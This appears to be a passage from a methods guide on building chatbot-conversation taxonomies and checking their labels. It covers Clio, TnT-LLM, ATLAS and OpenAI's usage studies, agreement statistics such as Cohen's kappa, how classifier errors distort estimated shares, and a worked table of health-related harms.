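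Wan and colleagues used 9,592 Bing Copilot conversations from August to October 2023, after removing harmful ones. When they used OpenAI's GPT-4, less than 0.5% of the test conversations ended up in the "other" category.

To measure accuracy, three of the researchers chose between the assigned label and a random one from the same list for each of 200 English conversations. They did not know which method had produced the labels. TnT-LLM with GPT-4 beat the methods that used k-means in most comparisons. Some of the k-means methods found accurate topics but did badly on intents, much as the housing example would suggest. These methods grouped embeddings of the conversations themselves rather than of summaries of the user's request, so the result is only weak evidence against Clio, which came out nine months later.

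Beating a random label is also an easy test. If a list of ten intents includes both "seeking information" and "asking questions", the random alternative for a conversation labelled with one will be the other only one time in nine, so the overlap will rarely lower the method's score. Wan and colleagues didn't score overlap separately. Even on this easy test, the three raters' agreement was only about 0.48 after correction for chance, perhaps partly because some of the lists they judged were poor.

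To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 fake conversations in 15 languages, based on 20 known categories. Clio summarized and grouped the conversations, then matched its groups to the 20 category names, which the researchers supplied. It was 94% accurate, compared with 5% for guessing. On a second set, based on 18 kinds of harmful or unethical request, it was 84% accurate.

Those are good results for summarizing and grouping, but they don't show that Clio would have produced the 20 categories itself. When it generated its own top-level categories, most were sensible, but many questions about geopolitics ended up under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Tamkin and colleagues call that technically correct, though such a category would be hard to use.

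People also checked Clio's work on real conversations. They found that 96% of 200 summaries were accurate, and that about 3% of the conversations in an average group didn't clearly belong there. The main problem was that summaries of long conversations about several things sometimes left out a request, usually keeping the more harmful one. This suits a safety team, but it would make harmless requests look slightly rarer than they are.

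### Having people correct the list

When the same model proposes the categories and uses them to label conversations, its mistakes can be hard to detect. If it misinterprets some kind of request in the first step, it will probably do so again in the second, and the labels will look consistent.

Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Generate, Validate, and Apply User Intent Taxonomies*, have people check and correct a model-made taxonomy of intents before anyone relies on it. They argue that this takes only "reasonable human effort" because people start from a draft. Wan and colleagues made a lighter correction to clarify their categories before labelling, but their accuracy scores are for the uncorrected lists.

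People can apply a model-made list of topics with moderate consistency. Zhang and colleagues had people label 100 WildChat conversations using 28 model-made topics. On the chance-corrected scale, agreement was 0.58 between pairs of people and 0.62 between people and the model. This agreement doesn't show that the topics were the right ones.

Microsoft's *AI in the Enterprise* brings in human judgement earlier. For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't read the office conversations they wanted to classify, so they ran TnT-LLM on WildChat and merged the results with categories from the company's product managers. The final taxonomy's meetings category almost certainly came from the managers, because the free chat pages behind WildChat weren't connected to anyone's calendar.

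Product managers know what a product can do, which helps them name the requests it receives, but they may include a category for a feature that hardly anyone uses. Merging their list with the one drawn from WildChat is still better here than using either alone, because WildChat reflects what people asked a different chatbot two or three years earlier.

The team then improved the labelling prompt by adding examples of right and wrong labels from WildChat. They continued as long as results improved on one set of examples and didn't get worse on a test set. This is a sensible way to write a prompt, but they used the test set to help decide when to stop, so it is no longer a fully independent check.

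### Google's ATLAS

In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) assign each group to a category in an official list instead of using the machine-made names as their taxonomy. This way, they don't have to classify every conversation separately. They sorted 14,653,926 interactions from two weeks in April 2026 into 550,407 groups, or about 27 interactions per group.

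ATLAS first uses software to remove personal information. A Gemini model then decides whether each interaction is part of someone's job and writes a summary suited to the list that will be used to classify it. For work, the summary covers the professional task and any specialized tools or knowledge. ATLAS groups the texts by linking those with similar embeddings and repeatedly merging the closest ones, rather than by k-means. A model names each group and places it in an official list, working down from broad categories to narrow ones. Work groups go under occupations and O\*NET tasks, and all others under the categories of the American Time Use Survey. The program shuffles the options every time because language models tend to favour options in certain positions.

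To test this, the researchers generated 16,050 work and 2,751 non-work conversations from known categories. Some were short fragments, others had messy attachments, and the researchers told the generating model to include typos. The table shows how often a group got the right label.

| Official list | Number of categories | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Time use, major categories | 17 | 72.8% |
| Time use, middle level | 108 | 42.9% |
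| Time use, detailed activities | 456 | 23.7% |
| Occupations, major groups | 23 | 71.6% |
| Occupations, minor groups | 98 | 58.4% |
| Occupations, individual titles | 1,016 | 42.5% |
| O\*NET tasks | 18,797 | 22.6% |

A label counts as correct if it matches the most common true category in the group. Conversations placed in the wrong group don't lower the score unless they outnumber the rest, so the share of conversations with the right label could be lower than the score.

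On synthetic conversations, Clio scored 94% with 20 categories, while ATLAS scored about 72% with 17 and with 23. These scores depend heavily on how difficult the researchers made the test, so the gap doesn't show that ATLAS is the worse tool. Clio's researchers chose their own categories, such as financial planning and theological questions, which are easy to tell apart. ATLAS used official categories, which are often harder to distinguish. For example, building a nest box with a ten-year-old goes in one major category if the child lives in the household and another if the child is a visiting nephew, and few people would mention this to a chatbot. Merging such pairs and pooling the many travel categories raised accuracy for detailed activities from 23.7% to 32.4%.

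Google's results look reasonably reliable for broad groups but not for single tasks. Iscenko and colleagues recognize this and prefer to use broad groupings, or to measure whether a task appears at all instead of how often. Measuring whether a task appears helps less than it seems to, because one wrongly labelled group could make a task appear.

Three people also labelled 120 of the real work groups. The model's agreement with their majority choice was high, at 0.83 for major occupational groups. But the labellers saw only the summaries of the groups, so they couldn't have noticed if a summary was wrong or a group combined unrelated conversations.

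### Privacy thresholds

Someone could be identified from a group made from only a few people's conversations, so companies set a minimum size. ATLAS drops any group with fewer than 10 users. *AI in the Enterprise* reports only totals that cover at least five users from five customer organizations. Clio sets minimums for both accounts and conversations, then uses a model to remove any group whose description still contains private details.

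These measures seem to work. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated checker found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions.

The minimum group size removes rare needs from the data, and which ones it removes depends partly on the grouping. Suppose 36 people ask about the same rare illness. If the program puts all their questions in one group, ATLAS keeps it. If it makes four groups of nine because some people asked about symptoms and others about treatment, ATLAS drops all four and the illness disappears from the data. The average group has about 27 interactions, so many groups are probably not far above the limit. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that the limit makes them underestimate the variety of languages people use, and it must also make them underestimate the variety of requests.

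The thresholds are therefore poorly suited to studying harm, where a few conversations can matter a lot. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it turns the thresholds off and lets only a small number of authorized staff see the results.

### Taxonomies of what agents do

A taxonomy of user messages misses most of what an agent does after a request. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that builds taxonomies from the record of an agent's steps, including its messages, tool calls and their results. The categories describe the agent's actions rather than the user's goals, but they can show where a request went wrong. For example, one category might contain every step in which an agent repeats a command that has just failed.

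The simplest version runs k-means on embeddings of the steps and has a model name the groups. In a more elaborate version, a coding agent explores the data, splits groups that are too broad and merges near-duplicates. It can define a category in several ways:

- By similarity, so that a step goes to the group whose centre is closest. This is cheap and covers every step.
- By a text pattern, such as the wording of an error message. This costs almost nothing, but misses steps that are worded differently.
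- By a written definition that a model applies to each step. This costs more, and someone has to rerun the model whenever a definition changes.

For written definitions, Taxi can use a new kind of model that picks from fixed options and gives probabilities without generating text. This makes the model much cheaper to run than an ordinary language model, though Dar still describes this part of Taxi as experimental.

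Taxi also keeps old versions of a taxonomy. People can't edit a published version, only replace it with a new one, and they can sort old steps with a new version or new steps with an old one. Few descriptions of chatbot taxonomies mention versioning, but anyone who wants to compare results over time will need it.

### Will the list fit the next set of conversations?

A common objection to machine-made taxonomies is that they fit the conversations they came from but not others, and there is some evidence for this. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on public collections, programming was common in all of them, but other large categories differed. WildChat had a great many requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, while LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test a model's limits. A taxonomy made from WildChat might well give Midjourney prompts more prominence than they would deserve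 elsewhere.

TnT-LLM's tiny "other" category doesn't answer the objection, because the test conversations came from the same product and the same ten weeks as those used to build the list. When Microsoft applied a list based partly on WildChat to its office chatbot, about 8% of messages were "ambiguous/other". The figures aren't strictly comparable, since some of those messages would have been unclear under any list, but one would expect a larger share when a list is applied to a different product.

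Category lists from separate runs won't match, even though a team could afford to make a new one every month at around $50 for 100,000 conversations. If 20% of conversations fall under "editing" in the spring list and 25% fall under "improving documents" in the autumn list, nobody can tell whether people are editing more. The team would have to label the spring conversations again with the autumn list, which is possible only if it still has them. The finished ATLAS dataset, for instance, contains neither the conversations nor their individual summaries.

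Fixed lists go out of date too, sometimes without anyone noticing. Dar warns that an old taxonomy can force a "stale lens" on new data. The danger is greatest when a program assigns every new item to the nearest existing group, however bad the fit. If people started asking a chatbot to negotiate with other people's chatbots, those requests might be counted as "writing emails", and the only sign would be a slight rise in that category. Offering the labelling model a "none of these" option makes such cases visible.

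Tracking trends requires a stable list, so the objection holds there, but it isn't a reason to avoid machine-made taxonomies. A team can keep one list for counting and derive a new one every few months to find categories the old list lacks. The conversations labelled "other" are a good place to start looking.

### Signs of a bad taxonomy

*Overlapping names* are the easiest problem to spot. Tamkin and colleagues give an example in which someone asks how to make a father character in the game Minecraft. Clio's bottom-level and top-level categories for this request are both named "Assist with video game development, from coding to creative design", and the category between them has nearly the same name. The researchers also note that several of Clio's groups may describe the same behaviour. This lowers the behaviour's place in a ranking, just as splitting writing into ten categories would lower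 writing's.

*A swollen "other" category* can have a name that makes it look like a real category. In the same set of examples, a question about what is real and a question about running out of memory while training a model were both placed under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". K-means has no "other" category unless someone adds one, so its coverage is always 100% and is not a useful measure. Reading 20 random conversations from each of the largest categories is a better check.

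*Categories that depend on the prompt* are harder to notice, because each list looks reasonable on its own. Some of this dependence is intentional, as when researchers ask for topics or for intents. But prompts can also contain preferences that suit one purpose and not another. In Clio's instructions for building the upper levels, clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". This suits Anthropic's safety work, but a designer who copied the prompt would get a list that made users look a little worse than they are.

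With both procedures, the categories can depend on chance. The results of k-means depend on its starting points, and language models can give different answers to the same prompt. In TnT-LLM, the order of the batches could also matter. Wan and colleagues ran their procedure 10 times and kept the list that did best on a separate set of conversations. That is a good way to get a usable list, but the best list's score doesn't show how different the other nine were.

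A team can measure this by making two lists with the same settings and labelling the same few hundred conversations with both. It then counts how many of the pairs of conversations that share a category under the first list also share one under the second. In the housing example, none do, because A and B share a category only under the first list, as do C and D.

Real lists should do much better than that, but they are unlikely to match perfectly. Tamkin and colleagues describe types of conversation as "a continuous manifold", meaning that they shade into one another without clear gaps. Two runs might separate editing from rewriting at different points. This does little harm if a team only wants to know how many people bring the chatbot a draft. But if a whole category, such as emotional support, appears in one run and disappears in the next, the team shouldn't report its size until it has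 read some of the conversations and written a definition by hand.

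## Labelling at scale and checking the labels

A language model can apply a list of definitions to a million messages, but it will get some of them wrong. If the mistakes are systematic, labelling more messages won't reduce the bias. To measure that bias, people have to label some of the messages themselves and compare their labels with the model's.

OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT is a good case to work through because its percentages are widely quoted and the researchers published most of their prompts, along with the results of their checks.

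### From a million conversations to five labels

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* sampled about 1.1 million conversations at random from May 2024 to June 2025, then one message at random from each. It excluded the business, under-age, logged-out and opted-out users described earlier, and any conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives the number as 1.5 million conversations. That figure may refer to a second sample of 1.58 million messages, from about 130,000 users whose occupations the researchers could analyse in aggregate.

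Drawing one message per conversation gives long conversations the same weight as short ones. In the earlier example of four people's chatbot use, it would put coding at about 40%, its share of conversations. The researchers reweighted the sample to match the number of messages sent each day, but this doesn't correct for differences in length between conversations on the same day. So OpenAI's "shares of messages" are probably closer to shares of conversations.

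The labelling had three steps:

1. A program called Privacy Filter removed personal information.
2. The labelling model received the message with the ten messages before it, each cut off at 5,000 characters.
3. The model chose a category, following a written prompt.

The researchers repeated the third step with five classifiers.

| Classifier | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Work | likely part of work, likely not |
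| Intent | Asking, Doing, Expressing |
| Topic | 24 categories, in seven broad groups |
| Work activity | O\*NET's 332 intermediate activities, or "ambiguous" |
| Interaction quality | good, bad, unknown |

The last one looks for signs of satisfaction in what the user writes next, so it also received the two messages that followed. It ran on GPT-5, and the others on the smaller GPT-5-mini. It is also the only one whose prompt OpenAI didn't publish.

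At least one of the prompts tells the model not to follow any instructions in the conversation. This is a sensible precaution in any labelling prompt, because much of the text being labelled is instructions, and a model asked to classify "translate this into French" might produce a translation instead.

### Asking, Doing and Expressing

The intent classifier has become popular with other researchers, partly because it is so short. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), for example, reuses it on the Australian part of WildChat. The definitions are roughly these:

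- Asking: the user wants information or advice that will help them be better informed or make better decisions. An example is "How do I create a budget for this quarter?"
- Doing: the user wants ChatGPT to perform a task, usually to produce something such as an email, a table or code.
- Expressing: the user is neither asking for information nor asking for a task.

Over the whole period, 49% of messages were Asking, 40% were Doing and 11% were Expressing.

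Expressing is a leftover class for messages that fit no other class, so it includes a message that says only "thanks" as well as one about loneliness. The researchers put 9% of work-related messages in it, and it seems unlikely that so many of them are emotional. Citing the 11% as the share of emotional use therefore misreads the definition.

The boundary between Asking and Doing is also blurred. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical blog post that shares the study's title, reports tests of the published prompts on made-up messages. The model labelled a question about how an email should look more professional as Asking, though the person presumably wants a better email. It labelled "helm set env variable during installation", which reads like a web search about a programming tool, as Doing. In another test, it labelled a casual remark at the end of a conversation otherwise entirely about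 work as not work.

The last test suggests that a model given the previous ten messages may not use them. The blogger concludes from it that a closing "thanks" would cause a whole conversation to be misclassified, which is a little unfair because OpenAI drew a random message, not the final one. A few invented examples can show that a kind of error exists, but not how common it is.

### Cohen's kappa

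The simplest way to compare two labellers is to count how often they agree. The trouble is that two people who both say "no" nearly all the time will agree nearly all the time, even if they never recognize the same "yes". *Cohen's kappa*, the chance-corrected scale behind many of the agreement scores in earlier sections, is meant to deal with this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

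Cohen's kappa is 1 when two labellers agree perfectly, 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each kept the same proportion of each label but assigned the labels at random.

Suppose two people read 100 messages and decide whether each one seeks emotional support.

| | Second person: yes | Second person: no |
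|---|---|---|
| First person: yes | 2 | 4 |
| First person: no | 4 | 90 |

They agree on 92 messages. Each said yes to 6% and no to 94%, so by chance they would both say yes 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.4% of the time and both say no 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.4% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 88.7%. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29, which most researchers would call poor.

Some researchers object that kappa is too harsh when one category dominates. *AROMA* (2026), a study of AI support for mental well-being, sorted segments of conversation by the type of support given, and about 83% were of a single type. Two people agreed on 81.2% of the segments, but their kappa was only 0.33. The researchers preferred Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gave 0.74.

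For the emotional-support example, AC1 is about 0.91, so the same 100 messages can yield a score of 0.29 or 0.91, depending on which formula the researcher picks. AC1 is defensible if the question is whether most labels are right. It is not reassuring for someone who wants to count requests for emotional support, because the two people each marked six messages and had only two in common. For a rare category, it is better to print the whole table of four numbers.

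### 149 public messages

OpenAI's researchers had promised not to read ChatGPT users' messages, so they checked the classifiers on the public WildChat collection. The blogger quoted above complains that they used only 149 conversations. The study's appendix table, as reproduced in the online tutorial *Inter-Annotator Agreement*, confirms that number for four of the classifiers but gives 100 for O\*NET activities.

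| Classifier | Items | Kappa between people | Kappa between model and most common human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 149 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Asking, Doing, Expressing | 149 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Topic (broad groups) | 149 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| O\*NET intermediate activity | 100 | 0.37 | none |
| Interaction quality | 149 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

If the test messages had the same mix of intents as the main sample, a score of 0.74 would mean that the model matched the most common human label for about 85% of messages, and a score of 0.60 would mean that two people chose the same label for about 76%.

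A majority vote is easier to match than an individual because it cancels out some individual slips, so the first three rows don't show that the model labels better than people do. Suppose there are two categories and each person is right 85% of the time, independently of the others. A fourth person would match any one of three colleagues 74.5% of the time, but would match their majority vote 81% of the time. The O\*NET row, which has no majority to compare with, is more impressive in a way. Adding the model as an extra labeller raised a group version of kappa from 0.34 to 0.47, so the model must on average have agreed with the people more than they agreed with each other. We can't tell from these figures whether the model found a sensible middle position or the people were careless with a list of 332 activities.

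The labels for interaction quality are the weakest. OpenAI reported that good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones by July 2025, but people barely agreed with each other, or with the model, about which were which. The researchers also compared the labels with users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which test satisfaction more directly than a stranger's guess. I would still give the quality chart much less weight than the one on intent, and outsiders can't try to improve the labelling prompt because they haven't seen it.

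The topic check covers only the seven broad groups, not the 24 categories within them. So there is no published agreement figure for "relationships and personal reflection", the category that makes up 1.9% of messages and is at the centre of the dispute over companionship. Reporting agreement for all 24 categories wouldn't have helped much, because 1.9% of the 149 messages checked is about three.

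The other limitation is that WildChat's users differ from ChatGPT's, as earlier comparisons showed. A classifier that does well on technically minded users might do worse on teenagers' parents or people writing in Urdu. But OpenAI released labels for 100,000 WildChat messages, so anyone who doubts a category can read the messages and judge, which is more useful than a larger validation sample kept private.

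### Which messages to check

Studies choose the messages for people to label in very different ways, and this choice can affect the score more than the classifier's quality does.

A random sample will contain few examples of rare categories, so researchers often oversample them. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, two people labelled 300 conversations, 100 for each of the model's three labels: completed, partially completed and not completed. They agreed with each other 62% of the time (kappa 0.25), and with the model 52% and 39% of the time. When the researchers reweighted the results to match the real mix of labels, estimated agreement with the model rose to 72% and 81%.

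Both sets of figures are correct. Reweighting could only have raised them that much if the labellers usually agreed with the model about the common label, "completed", and often disagreed about the other two. The 81% is therefore useful for judging how many of the labels are right overall, while the lower figures are more useful for studying unfinished conversations.

Another problem is that checking only the messages a classifier has picked out can't show how many it missed. It measures only *precision*, the share of the picked messages that really belong. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* used this kind of check, with a person reviewing 100 positive cases per category from each of two collections. The paper notes that it had only one reviewer, and a second might judge some cases differently. It recommends that the next check include awkward cases, such as corrections phrased as questions.

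Dropping the hard cases from a check can make the result look better than it should. For another dimension in *AROMA*, the model's kappa was 0.69 with one person and 0.59 with the other, but 0.73 with their consensus. The consensus covered only 79 of the 100 segments, because the two people disagreed about the other 21. The model presumably had the most trouble with those 21 too.

Researchers also need to keep the messages they use to improve a prompt separate from those they use for the final check. Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft tuned their O\*NET classifier on 95 conversations and left another 100 untouched until all the large runs had finished. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) reports nearly identical agreement with the human consensus on its tuning and test sets, a good sign that the researchers hadn't just fitted the prompt to a few examples. The researchers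 also reran the classifier on the conversations in their original languages, because they meant to use it that way.

Some teams skip the check because another team has already done one. *AI in the Enterprise* refers readers to Tomlinson and colleagues for validation because the measures are identical. But people checked that prompt on consumer chats, which differ from office chats, where a message may be full of project names and internal jargon. Privacy rules kept the team from reading the office chats, so the prompt remains unchecked on them.

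Agreement can be much higher where researchers can read real messages. For *When Less Is More* (2026), a study of how to manage the adoption of AI, three people labelled 1,000 queries from the platform's own logs as clearly work-related, weakly work-related or personal. Agreement among the three was 0.87, and the model's agreement with their majority was 0.82. These labellers knew something about the user's job, which probably explains part of the difference from OpenAI's 0.66 for a similar question. A question about tax law is work for an accountant but not for most other people, so even a careful reader can't label it reliably without knowing the user's job.

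Average agreement across all categories can hide an unreliable one, so it helps to decide in advance what to do with categories that fail. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) calculated kappa separately for each feature it coded in chatbots' replies about suicidal thoughts, and analysed only those above 0.60. It dropped the type of help a reply referred people to (0.54) and whether the chatbot went along with users who wanted to talk to nobody else (0.28). The 0.60 threshold is a convention, and a safety team would probably want to know how often chatbots went along with those users, but a percentage based on such unreliable labels could have been too high or too low.

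### Agreement isn't usefulness

Two people can agree perfectly on when a category applies even if the category is uninformative. One way to test whether labels are useful is to check whether they predict something outside the conversation.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) relates dialogue acts, which are labels for what an utterance does, to how well people later perform without AI. The researchers adapted their labels from a taxonomy of conversations between tutors and students. In two studies, with 139 and 111 people, participants solved a Connect Four or Othello puzzle with help from a chatbot and then similar puzzles without it. People who thought aloud to the chatbot tended to do better on the later puzzles (a correlation of 0.36), and people who asked directly for the answer tended to do worse (−0.22).

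These correlations don't show that thinking aloud helps, because better players may have more thoughts to voice. Li and colleagues had screened out people who already seemed skilled at the games, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. The result is still encouraging for a taxonomy builder, since the distinction between the two labels reflects a real difference between people. A finer analysis showed differences within the "thinking aloud" label that a high agreement score wouldn't have revealed. The label covered several things, and the chatbot could give quite different kinds of help in response to messages with it.

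### How errors distort shares

Two rates determine how far a published percentage is off. *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of messages in a category that the classifier correctly assigns to it. *Specificity* is the share of messages outside the category that the classifier correctly leaves out.

Suppose a classifier for emotional support has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, and labels 5% of messages as seeking support. Both rates sound respectable. This is what would lie behind the 5% in a sample of 10,000:

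| | Labelled yes | Labelled no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really seeks support | 208 | 52 | 260 |
| Doesn't | 292 | 9,448 | 9,740 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The true share is 2.6%, about half the published figure. The classifier wrongly gives a yes label to only 3% of the messages that don't belong, but those messages make up 97.4% of the total, so most of the yes labels are mistakes.

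Labelling errors make common categories look too rare. With the same error rates, a category that really makes up 40% of messages would come out at about 34%. Only categories with a true share below about 13% look too common. If error rates are similar for each category, a chart of twenty categories will therefore tend to look more even than people's real use. The distortion matters most for the small categories, which tend to be the ones that interest safety teams.

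Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reused OpenAI's intent prompt in *How People Use ChatGPT*, their study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, but redefined Expressing as sharing emotions, statements or reflections and added an "Other" category for items that fit no other category. On 194 items that people had also labelled, the classifier's recall for Expressing was 0.78 and its precision was 0.35, so it applied the label about 2.2 times as often as the people did.

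Precision depends on how common a category is in the sample, so dividing the published share by 2.2 would not reliably correct it. But the estimate that Expressing had reached at least a fifth of conversations is probably too high. When one of the researchers read 100 conversations labelled Expressing from each country, nearly all of them contained a request for information, advice or a task. One person described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap would be acceptable in India.

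The rise over time is harder to attribute to classifier error. Among 449 people with a long enough history, the Expressing share grew by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three. If a classifier's error rates stay constant, the measured change is the true change multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is less than 1, so the errors can shrink a trend but can't create one. But error rates can change. If people increasingly explain their personal situation before asking for something, a classifier that mistakes those explanations for Expressing will show a rise in Expressing when only the way people make requests has changed.

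### Correcting a share

The same arithmetic can be run backwards:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the example, this gives (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77, or 2.6%.

The formula can return impossible answers. For example, if the classifier had labelled only 2% of messages as seeking support, the estimated true share would be −1.3%. An impossible result means that either the sample was too small or the error rates don't apply to these messages. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the classifier is no better than a random guess and the formula divides by zero.

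Checking too few messages causes more trouble in practice. Suppose the specificity of 0.97 came from 100 messages, of which the classifier got 97 right. The real specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.915 to 0.99. At the top of that range, the corrected share is 5%, and towards the bottom it falls to zero. The correction then replaces a wrong number with a range so wide that it gives almost no information, though it does show how uncertain the estimate is.

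The error rates also have to come from similar messages. Applying error rates from WildChat to ChatGPT assumes that the classifier errs equally often on messages from both groups of users. The formula treats the human labels as correct, which is hard to defend where agreement between people is 0.47.

A more direct method is to have people label a random sample of the messages being counted, then subtract the model's average error in that sample from its overall figure. For example, the model might put 5% of all messages in a category, and 5.2% of the sample, while people put only 2.7% of the sample there. The corrected figure is then 5 − (5.2 − 2.7) = 2.5%. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. It needs no separate error rates, and the uncertainty of the result is easy to calculate. Another blog post about the OpenAI study, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, points out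 that OpenAI couldn't use this method because nobody was allowed to read the messages. A company could get around this by asking a random sample of users for permission to read one message each, although those who agreed might have duller conversations than those who refused.

### Writing falls from 34% to 21%

Since the original study, OpenAI has released its usage data as a regular series called Signals. The latest release, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), came out on October 26, 2026 and covers a million consumer messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) went through all 24 files and found that, besides the fall in writing, help with programming, maths and data analysis dropped from 13.5% to 4.6%, while images and other media rose from 2.0% to 8.8%.

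With a million messages, the sampling error on a figure like 34.1% is about a tenth of a percentage point, so these changes aren't sampling noise. They could still reflect a change in how OpenAI measures. The company says it used the same prompts as in the 2025 study, but the two sources don't quite match where they overlap.

| | 2025 study | Signals v3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, July 2024 | 36% | 34.1% |
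| Writing, latest | 24% (July 2025) | 21.4% (September 2026) |
| Technical help, July 2024 | 12% | 13.5% |
| Work-related, mid-2024 | 47% (June) | 51.6% (July) |
| Work-related, latest | 27% (June 2025) | 32.2% (September 2026) |

Writing declines in both, so the revision didn't create the decline, most of which had probably happened by the middle of 2025. But somebody who compared the study's 27% with the 32.2% from Signals would conclude that work use had recovered over the past year. The Signals figure was already nearly five points higher than the study's in the middle of 2024, a gap almost as large as the apparent recovery.

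Dates could explain part of the mismatch, because the study used moving averages and the two mid-2024 figures for work are a few weeks apart. The study also left out people who said they were under 18, while Signals includes only accounts with a declared age of at least 18, so people who never gave an age could be in the study but not in Signals. Rijo counts 23 detailed topics now instead of 24. A different model could also assign different labels even with identical prompts.

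Even a perfectly consistent series can be misread. In the original study, writing's share fell by a third between July 2024 and July 2025, but the total number of messages grew almost sixfold from June 2024 to June 2025, so people were sending about four times as many writing requests as before. The study suggests that technical help declined partly because programmers increasingly use AI through other software and through coding agents such as Codex, which Signals leaves out. OpenAI's *Data Dictionary*, written for an earlier release, warns that narrow series, such as topics within a single US state, vary more because they use far fewer messages.

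### Versions

The mismatch would matter less if users of the data could see what had changed between versions. A version number on the list of categories isn't enough for this, because the percentages depend on several other things:

- the full prompt, including the examples
- the labelling model and its settings
- how much of the conversation the model sees
- who and what the sample leaves out
- how the detailed categories add up to the broad ones

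The labelling model is the item people are most likely to forget. *Reliability check on my own dataset's annotation layer*, a forum post about a small collection of Turkish stories, describes a test in which four language models and a rule-based program used the same definition to judge whether a scene turned an abstract state into a concrete physical detail. A human reader said yes for 9 scenes out of 100, while the five machine labellers said yes for 0, 1, 40, 72 and 78. That definition requires more interpretation than "is this about work?", so most chatbot categories should be labelled more consistently. But a team that replaced its labelling model between spring and autumn could easily mistake the effect of the new model for a change in its users.

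The remedy is to run the old and new versions on the same messages for at least one month. Suppose the old version labels 24% of June messages as writing and the new one labels 22%. If the new version then gives 21% in September, writing has fallen by one percentage point, not three. A team that can keep the old messages should relabel all of them with the new version instead of relying on one overlapping month, because the gap between the versions may change over time.

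It also helps to keep a fixed set of a few hundred messages that people have labelled, and to test every new version of the classifier on it before using that version for anything else. The set should contain plenty of examples from the rare categories, and the team shouldn't use it to improve the prompt. It will slowly go out of date as people find new uses for chatbots, so someone has to add recent messages now and then and record when they did.

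A category should get a new name when its definition changes. "Expressing" means "neither of the other two" in OpenAI's data and "sharing emotions, statements, or reflections" in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella explain the difference clearly, but a reader who sees 11% in one chart and a fifth in another will probably think the countries differ.

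## Using a taxonomy to analyse harm

Accurate labels tell a safety team how common each kind of use is, but a common use may be harmless and a rare one can ruin somebody's life. To find the dangerous ones, the team can work through its taxonomy like this:

1. List the user actions, such as asking for a fact or handing over a task.
2. Cross them with topics and with groups of users, so that each combination is a cell in a table.
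3. For each cell, ask what would happen if the system gave a wrong answer, if it complied with a request it should have turned down, and if it refused.
4. Estimate how often each of these happens and how bad it would be.

Crossing TUNA's 57 request types with OpenAI's 24 topics gives a table of 1,368 cells, even before dividing users into groups. Combining TUNA's 14 strategies with OpenAI's seven broad topics gives only 98, so a team could start there and split the cells that worry it.

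### Three kinds of health request

This invented example fills in three cells for health.

| | Fact question | Request for a judgement | Delegated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "How many of these painkillers can I take in a day?" | "Is this chest pain worth a trip to hospital?" | "Reorder my prescriptions" |
| Wrong answer | The person takes too many | The person stays at home with a heart attack | The wrong strength arrives |
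| Compliance when the system should have held back | Someone in crisis learns what an overdose would be | Someone who wants to hear that it's nothing hears it | The system reorders a drug that the doctor has stopped |
| Refusal | The person reads the packet, or guesses | The person calls a doctor, or waits | The person runs out of medicine |
| Chance of catching a mistake | Good, because the packet gives the limit | Poor without a doctor | Poor until the parcel arrives |

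The topic is the same in all three columns, but the person relies on the system more from left to right. Shelby and colleagues make a similar point about TUNA's categories. Bad instructions can leave someone with broken equipment, and a bad assessment of a life plan can cause hardship. When the system acts by itself, the damage may be impossible to undo.

Dividing the users into groups changes the table again. A dose that is safe for a healthy adult could injure a toddler or someone with liver disease, so the right answer depends on who will take the drug. The message often won't reveal this.

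In the chest pain case, a refusal may be the best or worst of the three outcomes, depending on whether it comes with advice to call an ambulance. The refusal row is easy to forget because refusing looks like the safe choice.

### Harm in unexpected cells

Some mundane tasks, such as translation, carry privacy risks that few people would expect. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to label 5,000 WildChat conversations and compared the personal information in them across 21 kinds of task. Identifying details appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. People paste in whole letters and emails to translate, often with other people's names in them.

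They also looked for sensitive topics, such as drug habits or sexual preferences, that software for detecting names and addresses would miss, and found them in almost 15% of conversations. For example, a person might ask how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk without mentioning a name.

The figures are uncertain. The detector found some kind of identifying information in over 70% of all queries. That would put translation, at 48%, below average, so the 48% presumably uses a narrower definition. The detector also flagged names that may belong to fictional characters. The check on GPT-4's task labels measured only precision, on 20 conversations per category. Mireshghallah and colleagues also warn that WildChat might attract people with something sensitive to ask. The translation finding probably still holds, because people have to paste in the text they want translated, along with any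 personal information it contains.

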